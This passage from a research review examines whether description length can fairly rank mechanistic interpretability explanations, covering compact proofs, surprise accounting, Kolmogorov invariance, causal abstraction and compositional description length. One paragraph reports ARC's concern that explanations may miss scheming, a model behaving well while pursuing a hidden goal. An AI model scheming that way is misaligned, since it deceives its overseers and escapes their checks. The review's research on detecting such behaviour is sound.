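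| Total | Sum of the two | None | Sum of the two |
| Chosen in advance | The code | The permitted general arguments and the way of counting operations | The probabilities of networks and outputs before any explanation |

Compact proofs don't give a single score because operations and accuracy have no common unit. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy and the subcubic one guarantees 70.2% with a sixteenth of the operations, and the method gives no way to decide which is better. It ranks two explanations only when one allows a proof that is at least as short and at least as tight. The length also leaves out the general argument, so a theorem about all one-layer transformers can make a proof much shorter without being counted itself. Someone who starts with different theorems will measure different lengths for the same explanation.

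Surprise accounting uses a common unit, but the explanation's surprise depends on what we consider a typical circuit. ARC's count assumes that a NOT is as likely to be present as absent. If each place had a NOT only a tenth of the time, the two places in a pair would match with probability 0.82 and differ with probability 0.18. The seven matching pairs would then take 2.0 bits and the eight differing pairs 19.8, so the total surprise would rise from 23 to 29.8 bits. The full explanation would still have by far the lowest total, but a change of this size could reverse a closer ranking.

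This reference is harder to choose for a trained network. Random weights are a poor choice because training selects weights that produce the behaviour, so almost any useful structure would look like an enormous coincidence by comparison. ARC therefore expects to need to build the explanation alongside training, adjusting the explanation's free parameters by gradient descent to minimise total surprise.

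Surprise accounting also has a different purpose from a two-part code for the circuit's outputs. The shortest description of those outputs is "always TRUE", which is only a few bits long and doesn't mention the circuit. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and is used to judge explanations of why it behaves this way. Asserting that it always outputs TRUE doesn't explain why it does, so the 256 bits of surprise remain.

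### Work since 2024

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for testing mechanistic explanations produced by any method. Besides networks that find the largest number or combine rearrangements, researchers have applied compact proofs to networks that do modular addition, where the explanation is trigonometric. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing these proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand, as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. It proposes deriving the proofs from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features can span several layers, but leaves constructing a formal compact proof partly to future work.

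The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) recent research has moved from counting bits to estimating quantities efficiently. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a *matching sampling principle*, which the talk *Low probability estimation* explains as a conjecture that whenever someone can estimate a quantity by running a network on random inputs, some method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this for networks with wide layers and random weights. Its method, *cumulant propagation*, uses the weights to work out how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs, and it beat random sampling at estimating the expected loss. The paper conjectures that such methods can match any estimation procedure if they also have access to the training history or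 whatever else selected the weights.

This work in effect scores an explanation by accuracy and computation, as Gross and colleagues do, but with estimates in place of guarantees. The result for random networks is progress on the default assumption behind heuristic explanations, that there is no further structure, because that assumption is correct in a random network. It doesn't test whether the method can rank explanations of a trained network, where the structure is what needs explaining. None of this work has used compact proofs or surprise accounting to rank explanations of a trained language model.

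*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a difficulty that would remain in a larger model. ARC wants explanations that reveal *scheming*, in which a model behaves well while pursuing a hidden goal. But scheming may not affect the model's ordinary performance, so an explanation that uses its limited capacity for what matters to performance need not cover it. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that the organisation had much clearer answers to most of the post's questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

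## Does the description language decide which explanation is simplest?

Surprise accounting depends on what we consider a typical circuit, and every bit count depends similarly on its description language. A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity limits how much changing the language can change the length of the shortest description, but the limit is far too loose to guarantee that explanations a few hundred bits long will keep the same ranking.

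### The invariance theorem

Take two universal programming languages, U and V, and let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest U program that prints x. Because U is universal, someone can write a translator in it, a program that reads any V program and does what that program would do. Placing the translator in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

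where c is the length of the translator. The same argument in the other direction gives a second constant, c′. Neither depends on x, so the two languages can't disagree about the length of anything by more than the longer translator. This is the *invariance theorem*.

The theorem is useful for long data. If a sequence takes ten million bits to describe and the translators take 100,000 bits each, the description lengths in the two languages differ by at most 1%. For two fixed languages, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this depends on choosing the languages before the data. If we fix the data first, the difference between the two complexities can be "literally anything".

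Each explanation of a network has a fixed and fairly short length, so the constants in the invariance theorem matter. Suppose explanation A is m bits shorter than explanation B in language U. A could be up to c′ bits longer in V than in U, and B up to c bits shorter, so the theorem guarantees that A is still shorter in V only if m is greater than c + c′. A translator of 1,000 characters, which would be very compact for two practical programming languages, takes 8,000 bits. With two translators of that length, m would have to be more than 16,000 bits. The naive circuit for the name task in GPT-2 is only 35 bits shorter than the published one, and leaving out one edge of a circuit saves about 7 bits.

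### Giving the loser a short name

One can also design a description language to reverse any ranking. Suppose explanation A takes 200 bits in a universal language U and explanation B takes 300. Suppose V is a language in which the program "0" prints B, and any program that begins with "1" has the rest of its bits run as a U program. V is also universal because it can run everything that U can. In V, B takes one bit and A takes 201.

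The same trick works for any finite list. V can name n explanations 0, 10, 110 and so on, in any order we like, and reserve a string of n ones to introduce ordinary U programs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes this as a problem for every argument that rests on shortest programs, because a suitable choice of machine can make any string as simple as we like.

V is obviously rigged, but requiring short translators between V and a trusted language would not exclude it if the trusted language is U. Running U programs in V takes one extra bit. Running V programs in U takes a translator containing the 300 bits of B and a few instructions, which is much shorter than a translator between two real programming languages. A limit loose enough to admit ordinary languages would therefore admit V too.

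Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, considered the same requirement and concluded that it "just pushes the choice of the UTM to the reference machine". A UTM, or universal Turing machine, is the formal equivalent of a universal language. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable behaviour, they constructed a universal language with a very short program for an environment that never gives any reward again after the first deviation from that behaviour. An agent using this language follows the behaviour as long as it expects a reward above some small threshold. With a threshold of one thousandth, ordinary programs need at most ten extra bits to run in this language.

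This agent never gets evidence against the punishing environment, because as long as it obeys, that environment produces the same observations as the ordinary ones. Leike and Hutter contrast this with predicting a computable sequence, where changing the language adds only a limited number of errors, because a wrong hypothesis eventually makes a wrong prediction. Running more inputs likewise gives no evidence between explanations that match a network's outputs equally well, like the 85 XOR circuits, so it can never outweigh a language that favours one of them.

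### Green and grue

A rigged language is easy to spot when it contains a name for one particular explanation, but a language can also favour one hypothesis without looking rigged to the people who use it. Nelson Goodman gave an example in 1955. Something is *grue* if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses predict different colours for the next emerald.

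Whether green is simpler than grue depends on which words the language starts with. In English, the definition of grue has to mention observation. But someone who had learned "grue" and "bleen" instead (bleen means blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed) would have to define green as "grue and already observed, or bleen and not yet observed".

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes 21 characters. A program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever takes 65 if written in the obvious way. Someone who trusts the shorter program will expect another zero after the first ten. In a language whose basic printing instruction switches from 0 to 1 after ten symbols, the second program would be shorter, so the same person would expect a 1. Neth calls the machine for such a language "gruesome",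 and says the result depends on which operations the language treats as primitive.

Logic gates have the same symmetry, and here both languages are ordinary. NAND gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Logic textbooks usually start with AND, OR and NOT, and with those primitives AND takes one gate and NAND takes two. Chip designers use NAND as a building block. With NAND as the only primitive, NAND takes one gate and AND takes two, because AND is a NAND whose output goes into both inputs of another NAND. So whether AND or NAND is the simpler explanation of a neuron depends on which of these languages is used.

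For prediction, the standard reply to this problem is that versions of Ray Solomonoff's method based on different languages converge as data accumulate. The method predicts the next symbol of a sequence by weighting all programs according to their length. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to another problem. Solomonoff's predictions can't be computed exactly, and the usual answer is to use computable approximations, but different approximations don't always converge. A defender therefore has to give up either convergence or usability. Practical MDL replaces programs with weaker languages to make the method usable, so it can't rely on convergence to remove the effect of the language.

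### What is left of Occam's razor

Defenders of Solomonoff's method think it justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that weighting hypotheses by Kolmogorov complexity satisfies both Occam's razor and Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity makes the method work. Its main merit is that its predictions eventually become right for any sequence a computer could generate. The proof requires only that the method give every computable hypothesis some positive weight, however those weights relate to description length. Sterkenburg also notes that the same predictors can be defined in ways that have no connection to short descriptions.

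His other objection applies directly to rankings of explanations. Every computable method of prediction corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, because a probability p corresponds to a length of −log₂ p. Each method therefore gives higher probability to whatever is simpler in its own code. He argues that advice to prefer simplicity is empty until someone says which codes are legitimate, and that an argument for a particular code looks very much like an argument for a particular set of assumptions about the world. He thinks it is more useful to study those assumptions and where they hold.

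Different codes sometimes agree. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that networks with random weights are much more likely to compute functions with short descriptions. It measured description length with a common type of file compression, but Sterkenburg notes that the researchers report similar results with other measures of complexity. He accepts the finding as interesting and possibly significant, and treats it as a fact about one particular bias that still needs explaining.

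Sterkenburg does find an argument for Occam's razor in statistical learning theory, one that doesn't assume the best hypothesis is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another of his papers, which makes this argument. According to the theory, success on the sample is a better guide to success on new cases when a method chooses from a small set of hypotheses. This supports committing to a limited set of explanations before looking at the network, but it doesn't determine which explanations to put in the set.

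### A preference that came from the code

The choice of code has already decided one comparison between dictionaries of features. Directions A and B were each present on 10% of tokens, and both were present on 5%. Encoding each feature separately favoured the dictionary with an extra "A and B" feature, by 0.859 bits per token to 0.938. But each state of one dictionary corresponds to exactly one state of the other:

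| The token contains | Share of tokens | Active in the two-feature dictionary | Active in the three-feature dictionary | Bits in a joint code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85% | none | none | 0.23 |
| A only | 5% | A | "A without B" | 4.32 |
| B only | 5% | B | "B without A" | 4.32 |
| Both | 5% | A, B | "A and B" | 4.32 |

A sender can give each of these four states its own string, with a length that depends on how often the state occurs. The average length is 0.85 × 0.23 + 0.15 × 4.32, or 0.848 bits per token, with either dictionary, so splitting saves nothing in this code. The third direction still adds 5,376 bits to the decoder in the GPT-2 example, so the two-feature dictionary now gives the shorter total for any number of tokens. The ranking has reversed, although the activations, directions and accuracy are unchanged.

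In effect, the feature-by-feature code ranks these dictionaries by how close their features are to statistical independence. For the two-feature dictionary, it uses 0.090 bits more than the joint code because it ignores that A makes B more likely. For the three-feature dictionary, it uses only 0.012 bits more because the features are nearly independent.

The same thing happens with "animal" and "bird". When each feature has its own code, a dictionary with a general feature for all animals and a narrower one for birds takes more bits than a dictionary in which "animal" doesn't activate on birds. In a joint code, both take 0.569 bits per token. The apparent saving from feature absorption, where a specific feature replaces a general one on the inputs they share, therefore also comes from the code.

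Joint codes are impractical for all but small dictionaries. A dictionary of n on/off features has 2ⁿ possible states, which soon become too many to list, estimate frequencies for, or interpret one by one. The feature-by-feature code may well be better for human readers, but then the preference for a split dictionary rests on a claim about readers, which the choice of code builds into the bit count.

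### Precision and units

The choice of rounding can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one SAE has 1,024 features with 40 active on each token, another has 65,536 features with 30 active, and both are equally accurate. Naming a feature takes 10 bits in the small dictionary and 16 in the large one.

| Bits per feature strength | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 × 17 = 680 | 30 × 23 = 690 |
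| 8 | 40 × 18 = 720 | 30 × 24 = 720 |
| 9 | 40 × 19 = 760 | 30 × 25 = 750 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues round as coarsely as the error tolerance allows. This makes the choice of precision less arbitrary, but which explanation is simplest then depends on the tolerance.

The code for individual numbers also affects which weights count as simple. In the fraction code that Lan and colleagues use for weights, 1/3 takes 9 bits and 3/10 takes 15. A decimal code reverses the order, since 0.3 needs one digit and 1/3 needs several. The limit on the denominator matters too. Lan and colleagues convert trained weights to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000, so a weight of 0.333 becomes 333/1000, which takes 41 bits. With a limit of 100, it would become 1/3, which takes 9 bits.

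The standard training penalties on weight size treat any very small number as simpler than 1, no matter how much information its digits hold. Describing weights as fractions avoids this mistake, but it favors ratios of small whole numbers, a preference that has nothing to do with networks.

The choice of unit can also change which explanation is simplest. A circuit can be described as a list of heads, edges or single weights, and the circuit with the fewest heads need not have the fewest edges. When the weights are decomposed, α, the number of bits per unit of rank, determines whether two pieces count as one mechanism. Each of these settings can be reasonable, and a researcher can try several to see whether the ranking holds. A single total in bits doesn't show readers that other settings were possible.

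### Adding modulo 113

Perfectly accurate accounts of the same network can differ in length, as modular addition shows. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113², or 12,769, pairs of inputs. Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so a shorter table can cover just 6,441 pairs in about 44,000 bits.

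A short program replaces the whole table. In Python, `(a+b)%113` is nine characters long, or 72 bits, because Python has a symbol for the remainder. Without that symbol, `a+b-113*(a+b>112)` gives the same result in 17 characters. In a specialised language with remainders and only a few other operations, the rule would take perhaps 20 bits, most of them for the number 113 and the names of the inputs.

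Trained networks do something else. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned this task and found that it used trigonometry. In their account, the network converts each input into positions on several circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and going once around the circle takes care of the remainder. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs to obtain those of a + b, and gives each candidate answer c a score of

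Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

added up over the circles in use. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, so the correct answer has the highest score.

The network used five of 56 possible circles (k and 113 − k give the same cosines). Naming those five takes log₂ C(56, 5), or about 22 bits. The formula takes 67 characters, or 536 bits, in a compact Python version. This version even adds a and b directly, which the network doesn't do.

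| Account | Length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 87,000 bits | all |
| Add and take the remainder | 72 bits in Python | all |
| The same, without a symbol for the remainder | 136 bits in Python | all |
| Five circles | 536 bits in Python, and 22 to name the circles | all |

The shortest account of the behaviour is the rule people learn at school, not the trigonometric mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found. The school rule is shorter partly because of Python's choice of primitives. In a language with rotations but no whole-number addition, the trigonometric account would be short and the school rule would be awkward to state.

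However, changing the language wouldn't be enough to identify the network's mechanism, because the shortest trigonometric account is also wrong. Since 113 is prime, any one of the 56 circles gives the correct answer the highest score for every pair of inputs. Naming one circle takes at most 5.8 bits, compared with 22 for five. But with one circle, the correct answer leads the next best by only 0.0015, and a network with imprecise weights could easily lose that lead. Extra circles make the lead safer because a wrong answer rarely scores close to the maximum on five circles at once.

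The 22 bits therefore describe the network but don't help describe its answers. They start to save more bits than they use when the message also has to convey the output scores or the activations, which vary in waves with those five frequencies. The choice of what to describe matters here at least as much as the choice of description language.

### When any algorithm fits

Comparing the schoolbook rule with the inside of the network raises a further problem, because the rule talks about numbers and the network contains only activations. Someone has to say which activations stand for which variable. The function that does this is an *alignment map*. Testing an algorithm in this way is called *causal abstraction*, and the test goes as follows:

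1. Run the network on two inputs.
2. Use the map to find the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold a variable of the algorithm.
3. Replace that part in the first run with the corresponding part from the second.
4. Check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which pick out directions in the activations. This reflects the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store information in such directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

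Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that, under five assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce the same hidden state.
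- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the hidden state identifies the input. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and put that value in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can select a hidden state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, since one exists by the third assumption. The map carries out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to give different inputs different hidden states. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

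The assumptions are fairly mild. The team proved that the second assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory when the last layer is too narrow for the number of possible answers, although in practice language models seem able to produce every possible answer. The theorem proves only that a map exists, so the team also tested whether training could find one.

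### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to take four short vectors and say whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal. The network did this almost perfectly, and they tested it against algorithms that compute one or both equalities as an intermediate step. With linear maps, the accuracy under swaps fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer there. But accuracy was close to perfect in every layer when they used non-linear maps made from small invertible neural networks. The conclusion about where the network keeps these variables therefore depended on how powerful the maps were.

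The most flexible maps also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. But for one algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map, no better than guessing between two answers. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, and the team suspects that the maps they trained were too small. The theorem's claim about "any algorithm" is therefore about which maps exist, and training didn't find one for every algorithm even in this small case.

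A second experiment used the name task on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The right answer is the name that the sentence mentions only once, and the proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task, but the team could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were still random. Trained versions of the two smallest models fitted less well.

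The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers fitted it almost perfectly throughout training, even before it had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. The team finds this a tempting argument for the linear hypothesis but can't formalize it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may be solving part of it themselves.

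The results on random networks go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Explanations of random networks are also easier to rule out, because an algorithm that gives the right name wouldn't help shorten a message that had to convey the network's ordinary, noisy answers, without any swaps. This check doesn't help in the case the theorem covers, where the network solves the task and two algorithms give the same answers by different steps.

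Modular addition shows that a wrong explanation can get a perfect accuracy score even when only linear maps may be used to locate its variables in the network. Suppose a network follows the trigonometric account exactly. At some layer, its positions on the five circles determine a + b up to multiples of 113, and a linear map can find these positions. A different algorithm computes the ordinary sum, up to 224, and then takes the remainder. Swapping the circle positions between two runs produces exactly the answers this algorithm predicts, so it gets a perfect score. But the network never represents the ordinary sum, because 5 and 118 have the same position on every circle. The score doesn't detect this because it depends only on the final answer, which is 5 for both sums.

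### Charging for the map

If the map can compute what the algorithm is supposed to compute, an obvious response is to count the map as part of the explanation. The message would then consist of the algorithm, the map and corrections for the swaps that go wrong. This rules out the worst cases, because the map in the proof has to contain the algorithm's values for every input, so in general it would be about as long as a lookup table.

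Similar debates arose earlier about probes, because a powerful probe may learn a property itself even if the network doesn't use it. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed solutions, including Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's minimum description length probes, and consider the debate unresolved.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they match features from a model to recordings from a brain. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond linear regression* that a powerful enough map can turn the features of a network's early layer into those of a late layer, so it becomes pointless to ask which layer better resembles a brain area. They recommend estimating a map's complexity instead of classifying it as linear or non-linear, and they argue that the right amount of complexity depends on the research goal. For example, someone who only wants to predict brain activity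 as accurately as possible has no reason to restrict the map.

The map's length in bits depends on the same choices that affected the dictionaries, including precision. A single direction in a layer of 1,024 neurons takes about 7,200 bits at 7 bits per number, and each additional bit of precision adds about 1,000. The algorithms being compared may differ by only 20 bits, so unless they use the same map, the rounding of the map will matter more than the difference between them.

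The number of tests also affects which explanation is simplest. Suppose there are two possible answers, a linear map gives the predicted one in 95% of swaps, and a non-linear map gives it in all of them but takes 100,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the linear map's errors takes 0.286 bits per swap, so the non-linear map has the shorter total after about 350,000 swaps. In ordinary statistics the amount of data is limited, but here a researcher can make new swaps by pairing up inputs. With enough swaps, the more accurate map always has the shorter total, however long its description is.

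New inputs can change this verdict. Sutter and colleagues' maps for the name task had low accuracy on names that didn't occur in training, so a message covering many new names would need corrections for the non-linear map too. This is a reason to test on inputs that differ from the training data, however the bits are counted. Such tests won't settle every case, though, because some of the flexible maps in the other experiments did work on unseen data, and the team doesn't know why.

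The researcher must still choose a description language, which determines which maps have short descriptions. Linear maps have short descriptions if matrix multiplication is a primitive, and functions that turn a position on a circle into a number have short descriptions if angles are primitives. A researcher who thinks that networks store information in directions will choose the first language. Some evidence supports this view. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. Some features of language models, such as the days of the week, lie on circles, but a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains the circle.

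This evidence is partly circular because most of the searches used linear tools. Sutter and colleagues ask what we can learn about how networks store information if the methods assume an answer. They recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with independent reasons to expect linear features can restrict the map, while others have to trade its accuracy against its complexity without a principled way to weigh the two. Description length provides a way to weigh them, but only after the researcher has chosen the primitives. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* accepts that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's "subjective frame of reference".

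## What could justify one description language over another?

If the length of an explanation depends partly on who reads it, one option is to put everything about the reader into a separate term and calculate the rest from the network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a May 2026 workshop paper by Ward Gauderis, Thomas Dooms and colleagues, takes this approach. It is the fullest attempt so far to say which short descriptions deserve trust.

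### Separating the network from its reader

Gauderis and colleagues draw a network as a diagram in which boxes do computations, such as multiplying by a matrix, and wires carry the results to other boxes. The *representation cost* is the number of bits it takes to describe the wiring and what each box computes. The *interpretation cost* is the number of bits it takes to relate the boxes to concepts the reader already has. The sum of the two is the *compositional description length*.

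Given a fixed code, a computer can calculate the representation cost. The interpretation cost varies from reader to reader, and the paper gives no way to measure it. The paper also proves that the sum of the two costs is never smaller than the length of the shortest description of the explanation, because a reader who has the diagram, the boxes and the link to human concepts can work out the explanation from them. But the sum can be much larger than this length, so reducing it doesn't always shorten the explanation.

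Ordinary MDL adds the length of the hypothesis to the length needed to encode its errors. Gauderis and colleagues instead set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it, since researchers can inspect a network without noise. The limit applies to every box, so the explanation of a box must be detailed enough to reconstruct what it does. An explanation such as "this part computes some function" would be short but too vague to do that.

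Their worked example is a small linear classifier that turns 64 input numbers into scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or wire. The last two columns below keep their counts of parts but assign more bits to each box and wire.

| Account of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits at 16 per box or wire | At 64 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
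| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,240 | 2,288 |
| Animal and colour parts share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,304 | 2,464 |
| Animal and colour parts are separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,176 | 2,320 |

The choice of constants can change the result, although the paper notes that the specific constants matter less than which account is shorter. The separate account is shorter than the single matrix only if each box or wire takes fewer than about 75 bits to describe.

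An account that the paper doesn't list has an even shorter total under this code. Once the colour part stops using the intermediate step, the two matrices on the animal side can be multiplied into one with 64 weights. That leaves 7 boxes and wires and 128 weights, or 1,136 bits. This account gives the same outputs but omits a step that the network carries out. Requiring a match for every box of the original network rules it out, but Gauderis and colleagues point out that this requirement also rules out explanations of regularities that span several boxes. Requiring only the final output to match allows such explanations, but then their parts need not correspond to anything in the network.

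### A guarantee that needs the answer first

In Gauderis and colleagues' terms, a *refinement* redraws a network with different parts without changing what it computes. Their *parsimony criterion* is met when a refinement reduces representation cost by at least as much as it increases interpretation cost. The criterion follows from defining total description length as the sum of the two costs, and applying it requires knowing both.

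To avoid measuring the interpretation cost, they require the code to be *comonotonic*, meaning that if one model's description is no longer than another's, the first model is also no harder to interpret. With such a code, a refinement that lowers the representation cost never raises the interpretation cost, so it always meets the parsimony criterion. They suggest approaching this ideal by giving short descriptions to the kinds of model we expect to be readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones.

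The guarantee is valid, but to check that a code is comonotonic, we would have to know which of any two models people find easier to interpret, and that is the ranking the code was supposed to provide. Comonotonicity also requires that two models with equally long descriptions be exactly equally hard to interpret, because neither description is longer than the other. In the classifier example, any two models with the same numbers of boxes, wires and weights have equally long descriptions, whatever the values of the weights. The paper acknowledges that the code in its example is not comonotonic.

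Gauderis and colleagues add that if a network has no simpler interpretation, the failure to find a shorter description will reveal this. That works only with a comonotonic code. With any other code, the search could keep finding shorter descriptions that are no easier to understand, and the bit count would not distinguish them from simpler interpretations. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how close a practical code can come to being comonotonic.

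### Explanatory optimism

A comonotonic code is based on the belief that the regularities a network uses tend to be ones people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this belief *explanatory optimism*. The strong version holds that humans can understand everything important for a system's behaviour, provided the system's knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. The weak version holds this for most of the important behaviour. The alternative is that networks rely heavily on *alien concepts*, which nobody can translate into human terms.

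Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They leave the class of complexity and the meaning of "most" for future work to define, so nobody can test the conjecture in its present form. They do argue that interpretability needs the weak version, because it is unclear how the research could proceed if researchers couldn't understand most of a model's concepts. This gives researchers reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it doesn't show that it is.

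Even if the conjecture were proved, it wouldn't justify one description language over another. It concerns whether people could understand a network at all, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. People can understand both accounts of addition modulo 113, the schoolbook rule and the sum of cosines, so the conjecture gives no reason to choose between them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the best explanation depends on the reader's existing concepts and goals. A researcher who trains an SAE, for example, already assumes that features are sparse and linear. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise account than someone who wants to steer a chatbot. If they are right, we can ask at most that a description language suit a particular reader and purpose. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, and easier to answer than whether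 a language is right for everyone.

### Simplicity as one virtue among several

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the properties that philosophers of science have regarded as signs that an explanation is true. One is simplicity, which can mean the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, or its Kolmogorov complexity. They acknowledge that these three measures may rank explanations differently and that interpretability researchers have not settled which to use.

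Some of the other virtues have exact definitions. *Co-explanation* measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time. Suppose an explanation gives each of two yes-or-no observations a probability of one half but implies that they will agree. The observed pair then has a probability of one half instead of one quarter, so co-explanation is one bit. *Fruitfulness* is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when they proposed it. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit increases

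log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability the explanation gives to the observed data.

If we measure complexity in bits, this quantity is the negative of the total length of a two-part code. An explanation is therefore hard to vary if no small edit reduces its total description length. Changing the description language can change which explanations are hard to vary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Only fruitfulness can be measured without a description language, because a prediction about new data can be checked regardless of the explanation's length. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that their list-closing circuit would fail on long lists, and the prediction's success did not depend on counting edges. But new data can only help choose between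 explanations that predict different results. More clean inputs would never distinguish the 85 XOR circuits, so the tests would have to intervene inside the network.

*Evaluating Explanations* also presents SAEs as a case where counting bits succeeded. It claims that replacing L0 with description length prevents unwanted feature splitting, gives a principled dictionary size and makes explanations unique. These claims go beyond the experiments, since the test of dictionary size used only handwritten digits, and whether splitting saves bits depends on the code. Kola Ayonrinde also led the 2024 work that proposed choosing SAEs by description length, and is an author of the compositional framework, so these papers don't provide independent support for one another.

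### Replacing belief with hope

The compositional paper suggests in a footnote that readers who don't believe in explanatory optimism can use a *luckiness function*, which builds the same preference into the code as a hope rather than a belief.

The idea belongs to a newer form of MDL called *normalised maximum likelihood* (NML), which uses a single code for a whole family of hypotheses. For each possible data sequence, NML takes the probability under whichever hypothesis fits that sequence best. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so NML divides each of them by their sum. This adds the same number of bits to every sequence's code length, the logarithm of the sum. For ten coin tosses, the sum is 4.66, which adds 2.2 bits. A sequence with two 1s then takes 7.2 + 2.2 = 9.4 bits, which is less than the 10 bits needed to send it raw. The two-part code took 10.7 bits.

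For some model families, the normalizing sum in normalized maximum likelihood (NML) is infinite. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) handles these cases with luckiness, a weight on each hypothesis. A weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary NML, while a weight of 1 in one region and 0 elsewhere limits the code to that region. If we hope that 1s will be in the minority, we can give weight only to hypotheses where the probability of a 1 is at most one half. The sum then falls to 2.83, which adds 1.5 bits to the code length.

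| Ten tosses | Raw | NML | NML, hoping for few 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1s | 10 bits | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Eight 1s | 10 bits | 9.4 | 11.5 |

The message gets shorter if the hope is justified and longer if it isn't, but it is never more than 1.5 bits longer than with the best hypothesis in the favoured region. A researcher could similarly hope that a network is sparse or hierarchical, and being wrong would only make the description some bits longer.

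This guarantees something about the length of the message but not about the ranking of explanations. Two researchers with opposite hopes would both have valid codes with worst-case guarantees, but could rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) points out that a complexity measure defined this way varies with the luckiness function the user chooses.

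Grünwald and Roos agree that the choice is the user's and often partly subjective, but add that one luckiness function is often preferable for families with adjustable parameters. When the sum is infinite, a good default is to let the first few data points determine the weights. This makes ordinary statistics less arbitrary, but it is less useful here because we would learn about the network from the first few activations, not which explanations readers find easy.

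### Readers with limited time

The usual measures of description length also ignore how long a description takes to use, and a short program may take centuries to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit to the two-part code. They consider only programs that can both assign probabilities to the data and generate similar data within the limit. Among these, they choose the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the expected length of the data given the program. The length of that program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the rest of the sum is the data's *time-bounded entropy*.

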